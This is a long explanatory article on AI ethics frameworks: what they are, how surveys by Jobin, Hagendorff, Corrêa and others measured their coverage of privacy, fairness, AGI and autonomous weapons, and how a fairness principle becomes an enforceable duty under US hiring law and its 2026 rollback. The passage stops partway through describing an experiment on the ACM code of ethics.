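# AI ethics frameworks and their coverage of large language models, artificial general intelligence and autonomous weapons

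## What AI ethics frameworks are and which systems they were written for

An AI ethics framework is a published set of principles for developing and using artificial intelligence, usually without legal force. Governments, companies, universities, professional bodies and campaign groups have written them, at lengths ranging from a single web page to a book. A principle is a general norm, such as fairness or transparency, that states an aim without specifying what anyone must do. Lawyers call such norms soft law because they guide conduct but no court or regulator can enforce them as such.

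Most of the well-known frameworks date from 2016 to 2021, before ChatGPT introduced large language models to the general public in November 2022. They focus mainly on software that scores defendants, ranks job applicants or refuses loans.

### The wave of 2016 to 2019

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, against about 23% of the white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold the program, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides' figures were about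 right. Researchers then proved that an imperfect predictor cannot in general meet both standards of fairness when the two groups reoffend at different rates, so anyone who demands a fair score has to specify which standard they mean.

Two more cases made the news within days of each other in March 2018. Newspapers in London and New York reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users for political advertising, and that most of those users had never agreed to share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* discusses the affair as an attempt to steer voters, which may harm their autonomy if it succeeds. Then a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across the road. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver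 but not the company.

These cases contributed to the wave of frameworks, though only COMPAS came early enough to have helped start it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, drew up its Asilomar AI Principles at a conference in January 2017, and the engineering body IEEE published the second version of its *Ethically Aligned Design* that December. Still, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), a European proposal for a "good AI society", mentions such cases, listing deaths caused by autonomous vehicles and automated decisions about parole and creditworthiness among its concerns.

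Some of the motives for publishing frameworks were self-interested. Companies had an interest in showing that they could regulate themselves without new laws, which critics soon called "ethics washing". Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 AI ethics documents from around the world, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies published more of these than any other group, narrowly ahead of government agencies.

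### How far the documents agree

By early 2018, new sets of AI ethics principles were hard even for specialists to follow. Jessica Fjeld, a legal scholar at Harvard, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that she collected them "in a clutter of open browser tabs and printouts" and could not tell how similar they were. Her team and Jobin's each set out to measure that similarity.

Jobin and her co-authors coded the ethical values in all 84 documents and found eleven, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other values each appeared in fewer than half of the documents, including beneficence (doing good) in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, and solidarity in 6.

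*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Berkman Klein Center study by Fjeld and her colleagues, compared thirty-six prominent documents and found eight themes: fairness and non-discrimination, privacy, safety and security, accountability, transparency and explainability, the professional responsibility of developers, human control over the technology, and the promotion of human values. These themes largely overlap with the other survey's list.

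These counts are weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than they look, partly because the categories are so wide. Jobin and colleagues counted words as different as "equality", "accessibility", "remedy" and "non-bias" under justice and fairness, so two documents with nothing in common on the subject could both count towards that category. They acknowledge that the documents agree on the names of principles but differ in what those names mean. Transparency, for example, can mean that developers disclose their source code, their use of data, the limits of the system or the money invested in it, depending on the document. To achieve transparency, data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while private firms mostly suggested technical fixes.

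The sample was also geographically lopsided. The United States and the United Kingdom together issued more than a third of the documents, and African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. Agreement among people who read each other's drafts and sit on each other's committees is weaker evidence than agreement among people who work independently.

### Principles borrowed from medicine

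Much of the shared vocabulary comes from medical ethics. In 1979 the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles for that field: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let patients decide about their own treatment) and justice (distribute care and its burdens fairly). Floridi and colleagues took six prominent sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and tried to sort them under these four headings.

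Most of the principles of medical ethics carried over to AI easily, some with changes. Patients usually lose autonomy against their will, through illness or incapacity, whereas people who use AI give some of it up deliberately, because the tool is meant to take decisions off their hands. The framework therefore redefines autonomy as the power to decide which decisions to delegate and to take them back later, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

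All six documents included, in different words, a requirement that people be able to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them. Medicine's four principles had no obvious place for this requirement, so Floridi and his co-authors made it a fifth principle, explicability, which covers both "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?" They argued that the other four depend on it. People need some grasp of what a system is doing to tell whether it does good or harm, and they can't correct an injustice without knowing who caused it.

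*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a paper on medical AI, describes explicability as an umbrella term for a vast array of concepts from ethics and computer science. The analogy with medicine is also loose. A patient normally knows that a doctor is treating them and can refuse, while a job applicant may never learn that software read their application. Floridi and his co-authors saw this difficulty and asked whether humanity is the doctor or the patient. They answered that it could be either, depending on who "we" are, since a small fraction of people design the technology and nearly everyone else lives with the results.

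The scheme has lasted nonetheless. *Seen but overlooked*, a January 2026 paper on the place of animals in AI ethics, sets out the same five principles. The scheme also went almost directly into the most influential European document.

### The layers of a framework

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, recounts this in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group had 52 members, including Floridi. It published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust.

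The guidelines are a good model because they separate layers that other documents combine. The top layer is values, which here means the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The next layer is principles. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) used the names of the four principles of medical ethics and added explicability. *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) lists four principles in the final text: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence is no longer a principle, though something like it appears in the layer below.

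That next layer is a set of requirements, which are properties a system should have to be considered trustworthy. The draft listed ten requirements and the final version seven. The middle column below condenses the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the last column gives an example for a firm that uses software to rank job applicants.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Illustration: ranking job applicants |
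|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and oversee the system | A recruiter can overrule a score |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan | The same application gets the same score twice |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data and control its quality and access to it | Only the hiring team sees applicants' records |
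| Transparency | Developers can trace and explain decisions, and people know that they are dealing with AI | Applicants learn that software ranked them, and on what grounds |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible to all | The firm compares pass rates for men and women |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits all people, including future generations, and does not harm the environment | The firm considers people whom every employer's software turns down |
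| Accountability | Auditors can examine data, algorithms and design, and people can get redress | A rejected applicant can appeal to a named office |

The bottom layer is the assessment list, a set of questions that a team answers about its own system. Organisations tried out a first version between June and December 2019, and the group published the final version, known as ALTAI, in July 2020. For example, the right not to suffer discrimination supports the principle of fairness, which supports the fifth requirement in the table. Under the list, the team then has to say whether it has procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias in its data and algorithm. Each layer is more concrete than the one above it, and somebody has to make a choice that the higher layer left open. The problem with COMPAS arose because nobody had chosen between two meanings of "fair".

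Many frameworks contain only principles. The European framework goes further than most but, unlike a law, has no enforcement. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence said that the guidelines were not legally binding and were no substitute for regulation. The European Commission describes ALTAI as a self-assessment tool, which means that organisations assess their own answers. The group also warned in the draft that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes". This is good advice, but a checklist cannot make organisations follow it.

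### The system the authors had in mind

The job-applicant example fits the table well because a hiring screen is a typical narrow decision system, meaning an AI system built for one defined task. The developer takes past applications, marks which candidates the firm hired or which of them did well, and trains a model to find the patterns that distinguish those candidates from the rest. The model then scores each new application, and the firm interviews the applicants with the highest scores.

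Four features of such a system make an ethics framework workable. It has one purpose, so its makers can define a correct score and measure how often the model gets it wrong. It affects a known group, the people who applied, so an auditor can count who got through. It informs one decision per applicant, whether to interview or reject them, so it is clear what the employer would have to explain. The employer alone is responsible for the result.

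In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool with the kind of fault that these features make visible. Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Anyone with access to the tool could test for this by changing a word in a CV and seeing whether the score changed.

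Real systems don't fit this type neatly, because responsibility is often already split between the vendor and the user. A vendor often builds a hiring screen and sells it to hundreds of employers, much as Northpointe sold COMPAS and judges used it. But the parties are few and usually have a contract, and a regulator can find them.

The frameworks' examples show that they were written with narrow systems in mind, though hardly any framework said so. The European draft said that it covered AI applications in general, and the guidelines' definition of AI (roughly, software that pursues a goal people give it by gathering data, reasoning about it and choosing an action) would include almost any AI system. But the draft contrasted a system that recommends songs with one that recommends a critical medical treatment, and it called for attention to imbalances of power between employers and employees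 or businesses and consumers. The 84 documents in the survey by Jobin and colleagues include texts on radiology, court systems, self-driving cars and discrimination in machine learning.

At least some frameworks looked beyond hiring and credit. The same 84 documents include the Asilomar principles, which mention an AI arms race and systems that improve themselves, and the 2018 charter of OpenAI, a company whose declared aim is general intelligence. A British parliamentary committee wrote in 2018 that AI should never have the autonomous power "to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". Such documents tended to cover these subjects in a line or two of principle, without the requirements and checklists that the Europeans worked out for ordinary applications.

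### Three technologies that fit the picture badly

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, systems built for a narrow set of tasks are less likely to raise new issues than more flexible and autonomous ones. Large language models and artificial general intelligence would be more likely to raise such issues because of their flexibility, and autonomous weapons because of the kind of decision people hand over to them.

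A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text, and people can use it for many tasks its developer did not specify. Most of the training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, and the model's ability to translate, summarise, write code or rank job applicants comes from that training. EU law uses the broader term "general-purpose AI model", which covers most LLMs, for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products.

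Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while other definitions are based on how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks, regardless of their economic value. People can therefore agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

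An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With a military decision-support system, by contrast, software proposes targets or actions and a person formally decides. In practice the difference can be small, since a person who approves each proposal within a few seconds may be deciding very little. The 2019 European guidelines briefly mention both autonomous weapons and AGI among their areas of concern.

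## What surveys of the documents find about coverage

Several groups of researchers have collected AI ethics documents and counted how many cover each topic. Their totals are good evidence about privacy and fairness but much weaker evidence about AGI and autonomous weapons, mainly because few of the researchers gave those subjects their own category. Whether a brief mention of either subject, like the ones in the European guidelines, counts as coverage also depends on the researcher.

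### How researchers measure coverage

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI ethics frameworks, so surveys have to search for documents and set rules for excluding some of them. For *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) searched six databases for phrases such as "AI ethics" and "AI guidelines" and followed every link in the first 25 results. He excluded documents more than five years old, most company policies, anything specifically about robots or big data, and documents about a single country other than the United States or China. He used only texts in English.

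Such rules affect a survey's results. Hagendorff points out that a sample without guidelines on robots will lack the issues connected with robots. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, add that autonomous weapons, such as combat drones, are robots. A survey that leaves out robotics may therefore miss some of what people have written about autonomous weapons.

Researchers also need a list of topics and a way to match passages to them. They can read the documents themselves or have a program search for words. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, used a program on 27 sets of principles. They chose keywords for ten topics and used word vectors to find other words with similar meanings. These vectors represent each word as a list of numbers learned from news articles, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.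 The program ranked candidates by their closeness to each keyword, and the researchers cut off the ranking at the first word that obviously meant something else.

Searches using the longer word lists found significantly more topics in the same documents, so a low count can simply mean that the list was too short. Words with several meanings also make the counts less reliable. "Race" refers to competition between developers or countries in the Asilomar principles, but appears next to gender and sexual orientation in a trade union federation's principles. "Self-improvement" refers to a danger from machines that improve themselves in the Asilomar principles, and to a duty of researchers in the guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

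Surveys differ in how much text they require before counting a topic as covered. Zeng and colleagues required only a single keyword. Hagendorff required at least a paragraph of explicit discussion, except in documents so short that they contain only brief mentions.

These choices can change a result a great deal. Jobin and colleagues found privacy in 56% of their documents, and Hagendorff found it in 82% of his. Corrêa and colleagues report that the Berkman Klein Center found it in 97%. The figures differ this much even though the three samples overlap and privacy is a familiar idea and term, so counts of vaguer or newer subjects probably depend even more on the method.

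### The count of 22 guidelines

Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines, ranging from a 75-word list by Microsoft to an IEEE volume of more than 100,000 words. He gave each one equal weight in his totals, some of which are below.

| Topic | Guidelines that cover it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 18 |
| Fairness, non-discrimination and justice | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Transparency | 16 |
| Safety and cybersecurity | 16 |
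| Common good, sustainability and well-being | 16 |
| Human oversight, control and auditing | 12 |
| Future of employment and workers' rights | 9 |
| Dual use, the military or an AI arms race | 8 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 3 |
| Hidden costs, such as energy use and the work of labelling data | 2 |

Hagendorff argues that the most common topics are those for which engineers have or can develop technical fixes. That explanation works well for privacy and fairness, because companies had already released software for detecting bias and researchers had methods for training models without exposing personal data. It works less well for the common good, which 16 guidelines cover even though it can't be reduced to a formula.

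The figure of 8 for military matters comes from a category that combines several subjects. One is "dual use", which means that people can turn a civilian technology to harmful ends, so a document about criminals who misuse ordinary software gets the same mark as one about weapons that choose their own targets. Hagendorff's 2019 preprint, *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, has a table showing which guidelines in an earlier sample of 21 got the mark. The marked documents include the Asilomar principles, Google's principles and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of ways to abuse AI. The European guidelines have no mark, even though they mention autonomous weapons. Probably fewer than 8 guidelines discuss autonomous weapons at any length, though more than 8 mention them.

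### Was AGI really absent?

Hagendorff's table has no row for AGI, but he reports in the text that the guidelines do not discuss it. He judged this omission differently in the two versions of the paper. In the 2019 preprint, he called it "the most striking aspect" that no guideline discussed the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats, because both were discussed at length elsewhere.

In the published version he divided omissions into those without any good reason, such as political abuse of AI, and those that authors could justify. He put AGI and machine consciousness in the second group because he considered both technologies "purely speculative". But he wrote that guidelines could discuss AGI when addressing whether to prohibit certain lines of research, since a significant part of the AI community thought AGI likely.

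The two samples differ by one document, a 2019 report from the AI Now Institute, so new evidence can hardly explain the change. Counting documents cannot show whether an omission is a fault, because that depends on how likely the omitted development is and how bad it would be.

The claim that AGI is absent is also wrong for his own sample. The Asilomar principles mention existential risks, and the OpenAI Charter is about AGI throughout. At 646 and 441 words, both are short enough to fall under his exception for brief mentions. The 2016 version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* has a whole chapter on the safety of AGI, which meets his usual requirement of a paragraph. At least three of the 22 guidelines therefore cover AGI, as many as cover the protection of whistleblowers.

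Hagendorff's sentence in the preprint covered existential threats as well as malevolent machines, and in the published version he wrote about AGI in general. The preprint's claim might be defensible if it were only about malevolent machines, since few guidelines describe them.

An earlier survey by Zeng and colleagues, which Hagendorff cites, had a similar result. It checked 27 proposals for ten topics, one of which was AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Most of the proposals, including the software company SAP's principles, left that topic out, but one covered all ten. This is good evidence that most early frameworks ignored AGI, but no evidence that all of them did.

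Hagendorff's explanation for the gap is also weak. He suggested that guidelines omit AGI because most of their authors have a background in computer science, and that "real" experts generally find the idea rather absurd. OpenAI doesn't fit this explanation well, since its staff included many such experts who were trying to build AGI.

### The survey of 200 documents

Corrêa and colleagues assembled a much larger sample. They combined an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, with the collection that Zeng's team had started, and searched the web for more. This gave them 200 documents from 37 countries. Although their paper is from 2024, 64.5% of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018.

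Ten researchers first divided up the documents and recorded the principles in each. One member of the team then went through all 200 and sorted them by type, taking doubtful cases to the group. A single reader applies a more consistent standard than ten would, but any oddity in that reader's judgement affects every document.

One of the classifications sorts the documents by the problems that motivated them. The team classed 47% as short-term, meaning that they deal mainly with existing systems and problems such as discrimination, opacity and privacy. About 2% were long-term, dealing mainly with systems that do not yet exist, such as misaligned AGI (AGI whose aims conflict with people's) and superintelligence. The other 52% did both. Elsewhere the paper gives the long-term figure as 1.5%, which would be three documents.

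The 52% doesn't show how many frameworks cover AGI, because the mixed category includes autonomous weapons, job losses, environmental sustainability, interference in democratic processes and the need to update education as well as existential risks. A document mostly about biased hiring software could enter this category with a paragraph on either retraining workers or superintelligence. The share of documents that discuss AGI could therefore be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half, and the share that discuss autonomous weapons is just as uncertain.

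Corrêa and colleagues make the opposite mistake when they cite the smaller number, 1.5%, as a sign that AI's long-term impacts get little attention. They suggest possible reasons, such as that the AI community finds these problems unreal or less urgent than others. But the 1.5% includes only documents that concentrate on the long term, and by the team's own definition, documents in the mixed category also address long-term impacts.

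They also found that only 111 of the 200 documents try to define AI. In the other 89, readers often can't tell whether "AI systems" includes machines with general intelligence.

The figures on legal force are more reliable, since it is easier to tell whether a document proposes binding rules than what its authors were worried about. About 98% of the documents offer soft law and 4.5% (nine documents) contain stricter, legally binding rules; some contain both. The team's percentages imply that governments wrote all nine, but fewer than one in five government documents proposed anything binding.

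The team published its database, which summarizes and links to each document. Anyone who wanted a proper count of how many cover AGI or autonomous weapons could recode the same 200 texts.

### Principles and the material for applying them

Another measure of coverage is whether a subject appears in the tools people use to apply ethical principles, as well as in the principles themselves. For *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) inspected more than 350 reports and websites and kept 100. From these they took sets of principles from 29 countries and 121 "implementations". The implementations include 26 guidelines, 20 laws, 28 pieces of software and 10 training courses, as well as standards and checklists.

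AGI is one of the five gaps they report. They write that most principles cover broad aspects of AGI, but the implementation material does not discuss it. They accept that AGI does not exist yet but want people to anticipate the ethical problems because the technology is maturing quickly.

This is plausible, because a principle of human control is general enough to apply to a future machine, while a checklist needs questions that a team can answer about its current system. But the evidence is thin. The survey counted 33 keywords, from fairness to accuracy, but AGI was not among them, and it gives no figure for how many principles touch on AGI.

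Much of the implementation material could not have discussed AGI. The laws are mostly statutes on privacy and data protection, the oldest from 1974, and many of the software tools check models for bias or help explain their output. The list of guidelines is also loose, since it includes Hagendorff's article and the survey by Jobin and colleagues, neither of which is a guideline. It also includes the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which has a chapter on AGI, so even this list contains some coverage of the subject.

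Tidjon and Khomh present their result as agreeing with Hagendorff's, but it does not independently confirm his. They left most of his 22 guidelines out of their own review because he had already summarised them, and repeated his finding that the guidelines did not discuss AGI. Corrêa and colleagues also cite the lack of discussion of AGI safety as one of the points in Hagendorff's work that motivated theirs, so the claim's appearance in three papers does not mean that three teams checked it.

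### Documents from after ChatGPT

None of these surveys has a category for large language models, which is unsurprising given the dates of the documents. Hagendorff observed that the guidelines refer to "AI" and very rarely use a more specific term. A search for "language model" would probably have found little, but the principles could still apply to language models.

The closest evidence concerns harms now associated with language models. Hagendorff wrote that hardly any guideline discussed political abuse through automated propaganda, bots, fake news or deepfakes. But Corrêa and colleagues found enough material on truthfulness to make it one of their 17 groups of principles. Under this principle, AI should provide truthful information, and people should not be deceived when they interact with it.

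*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) does include recent documents, though of a different kind. It covers 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers. The classifications of these texts come from an existing project that used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The project's researchers chose that model after comparing several with human reviewers on six documents, a small trial for a job of this size.

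The method improves on a count of mentions. For each of 24 risks, a document scores 1 if it does not mention the risk, 2 if it gives the risk a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 if it sets out measures with clear procedures. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention the risk, and depth is the share of documents mentioning the risk that score 3. If 200 of the 684 documents mentioned a risk and 50 of those scored 3, breadth would be 29% and depth 25%.

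Most documents that mention a risk give it no more than a few sentences. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it receive the top score. The team applied a similar scale to 14 sectors of the economy and government, and national security was among those with the most coverage. That sector includes far more than weapons, so its high score does not show how well the documents cover autonomous weapons.

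Neither Hung's team nor the earlier researchers repeated Hagendorff's count on ethics frameworks published after ChatGPT's release. The federal documents come from one country, many are laws or bills, and the main categories are risks and sectors rather than kinds of AI. A newer count may exist, but the familiar percentages mostly describe frameworks written around 2018, so they do not show whether later authors filled the gaps.

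### What a count leaves open

Counting works best for finding neglected subjects. When only 2 of 22 guidelines discuss the hidden costs of AI, a slightly different threshold for what counts as discussion would be unlikely to make them a major theme. Counts can also show which words most authors use and roughly when a topic became popular.

These surveys are a poor guide to which systems a framework applies to. A principle of fairness applies to a language model that ranks job applicants even if its authors had never heard of language models. A sentence that warns against an arms race counts as coverage, even though it doesn't require any army to do anything. Hung and colleagues caution that a risk with little coverage in their own results may still be under control, because general laws that never mention AI can apply to it.

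A framework can mention a subject without changing what anyone does. In a 2018 experiment that Hagendorff describes, McNamara and colleagues presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with ethical dilemmas from software work, about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, but their answers did not differ significantly from the others' on any dilemma. Hagendorff concludes that such codes have almost no effect. The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because reading a code before answering a questionnaire is a much weaker influence than working for an employer who enforces it.

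## How a principle becomes an obligation, and where the process fails

A principle alone rarely makes anyone do anything. For a statement about fairness to change a hiring screen, somebody has to decide that the statement covers the screen, assign a particular party a duty based on it, check whether that party has met the duty, and act if it hasn't. American employment law provides for all of these steps in hiring. It also shows how the process can fail, because the US government spent much of 2026 dismantling parts of it.

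### Five steps from text to conduct

| Step | What it takes in | What it produces | In the case of a hiring screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A description of a technology and of the people who make or use it | A list of who and what the rules cover | Employers that select staff with tests or software |
| Principle | The interests that the technology could harm | A general aim | Fairness to applicants |
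| Requirement | The aim, plus facts about the particular use | A duty for a named party | An employer may not use a screen that puts women at a disadvantage unless the screen relates to the job |
| Test | The duty, plus data about the system | A result that outsiders can check | Women's pass rate divided by men's |
| Enforcement | The result, plus an institution with power over the party | A consequence | A court orders the employer to drop the screen |

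The 2019 European guidelines stop at requirements and a checklist that partly serves as a test. Any step can fail even if the others succeed. For example, requirements don't apply to a system outside the document's scope, however good they are, and nobody has to act on a test result unless a duty requires it.

Turning a principle into a requirement is difficult because people can't simply deduce one from the other. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that people have to make new value judgements at each stage, in light of the technology, its use and local norms, and that each judgement needs its own justification. Most of the documents that Jobin and colleagues surveyed call for transparency, but if Mittelstadt is right, their agreement on the principle lends little support to any particular rule about what an employer must disclose.

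### A hiring screen with a ratio of 0.75

Suppose a company's software passes 60 of 100 male applicants to the interview stage and 45 of 100 female applicants. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", American agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts one group at a disadvantage. If the software had passed three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, which meets the threshold.

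The rule is only a rough guide. If men and women were equally likely to pass, a gap of at least 15 percentage points would still occur about 4% of the time with 100 applicants in each group. If 12 men and 9 women pass out of 20 in each group, the ratio is again 0.75, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than 40% of the time.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines are based on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Because Title VII applies to employers, the company has to answer for the 0.75 even if it bought the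 software from a vendor.

Courts and Congress took 27 years to settle what this duty means for a test that treats everyone alike on paper. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the lawyers who advise the US executive branch, recounts the history. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that the requirements were unlawful anyway.

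In 1989, in a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Court ruled that plaintiffs must identify the specific practice that caused a gap and prove that the practice had no business justification. In 1991, Congress wrote this kind of liability, known as disparate impact, into the statute and required employers to prove the justification instead.

A rejected woman who sues has to show that the screen caused the gap. The company then has to show that the screen is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might produce a study in which people with high scores did the job better. She can still win by showing that the company refused to adopt an equally effective screen with a smaller gap. If she wins, a court can order the company to stop using the software. The ratio doesn't decide the case, but it gives her grounds to make the company justify its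 screen to someone outside the company.

### The same screen under a principle alone

In a country without such a law, the same company with the same numbers might have published a principle that its AI will treat applicants fairly. Nothing would oblige it to calculate the ratio. If its staff did so anyway, one manager could argue that the software is fair because it applies the same criteria to everybody, and another that a fair screen would pass men and women at similar rates. The principle supports both arguments. Mittelstadt describes fairness as an essentially contested concept, meaning that people can reasonably understand it in conflicting ways because of their wider moral and political beliefs.

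The company can then retrain the software, order a study, or do nothing. The women it turned down have no right to see the pass rates. If the company has set up an appeals office, its own employees judge the appeals. A journalist or whistleblower might embarrass the company into acting, but Mittelstadt points out that reputational risk matters only while the public remembers.

One partial exception is that many countries ban misleading claims by businesses, so a regulator might hold a company to a precise public promise, such as keeping the ratio above 0.8. A promise to be fair is probably too vague to enforce this way, which gives cautious companies a reason to keep their principles general.

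### Losing the test while keeping the law

In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel said the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent. The Office objects that this pushes employers towards discrimination. The company in the example could reach 0.8 by passing three more women because they are women. Similarly, New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for fear of a lawsuit after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself unlawful discrimination.

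This is a serious objection to treating the four-fifths ratio as a target. It is a weaker objection to using the ratio as a reason to investigate, since a company can respond without looking at anybody's sex, by checking whether its screen predicts good work.

Under the Office's reading of the statute, the company would only have to show that the screen is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and a ratio of 0.75 would seldom lead to liability. The opinion states the executive branch's position, which courts don't have to accept.

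Federal agencies are still withdrawing the guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the office that runs the federal civil service removed its references to them in July 2026, and the Department of Labor's version lapsed in October. On 16 October the EEOC, whose version matters most to private employers, sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts, which probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. Employers' existing obligations generally continue until such a rule takes effect. The National Law Review reports elsewhere that the EEOC has also taken down its guidance on measuring adverse impact in AI hiring tools.

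Enforcement is shrinking too. On 28 October the EEOC voted to withdraw its guidance on applicants' criminal records. The National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* predicts that the agency will keep declining disparate-impact complaints and will send complainants letters that allow them to sue on their own. New Jersey and Illinois also have their own rules on AI in hiring.

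But a single rejected applicant doesn't know how many men and women passed. A separate EEOC proposal would end employers' duty to keep the data by race, sex and ethnicity needed to work that out. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a different EEOC rule, sent for review in November, that would end the broader workforce reports larger employers have filed every year for nearly 60 years. If all of this goes through, Title VII will still forbid the same conduct, but far fewer people will be able to show that an employer has broken it.

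### Why principles worked better in medicine

AI ethics took much of its vocabulary from medicine. Mittelstadt's main argument is that principles influence doctors because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

Medicine has a common aim, the health of the patient. The law backs it with fiduciary duties, which oblige doctors to put their patients' interests first. Private companies develop most AI, and they owe their duties to their shareholders. AI development has no equivalent of the patient, whose interests take priority from the outset. In automated hiring, for example, the employer wants to fill posts cheaply and the applicants want the job.

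Medicine also has a long professional history, including failures that changed its rules. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic about doctors' duty to do patients good, and respect for patients' own choices grew only later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules of the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history. Mittelstadt finds the codes of the main computing associations short and theoretical by comparison.

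Hospitals have proven ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees, policies and precedents, so doctors seldom need to consult the principles directly. AI researchers have developed methods for bringing values into design, but have mostly tried them in universities. A team can use these methods to discuss privacy, for example, without finding out how well the finished system protects it.

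The remaining difference is accountability. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. A computing association can expel an engineer, but the engineer can carry on working as before.

Mittelstadt anticipates the objection that hospitals and drug companies also face commercial pressure, and answers that strict regulation limits how far they can act on it. He was writing in 2019, before any general law on AI, so his point about accountability is weaker where such a law now applies.

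The hiring case also suggests that the four conditions are not equally necessary. Employers and applicants have no common aim, a manager needs no licence to hire people, and recruiters have nothing like the Hippocratic oath. Employers still had to justify their tests under Title VII, because Congress imposed a duty on them, and courts and an agency worked out what it required. Legal accountability can apparently make up for the lack of a shared professional culture if somebody translates the principle into specific requirements.

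One of Mittelstadt's own proposals relies on accountability in this way. He suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as police facial recognition. He finds it odd that governments license professionals but not the people who build software to replace them, though he admits that earlier proposals to license software engineers had little success.

### Reading a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), the experiment behind Hagendorff's pessimism about codes, tested whether a code changes decisions when nobody enforces it. The researchers told students and professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The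 other read that the backbone was the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), saw a short version of it and could open the full text.

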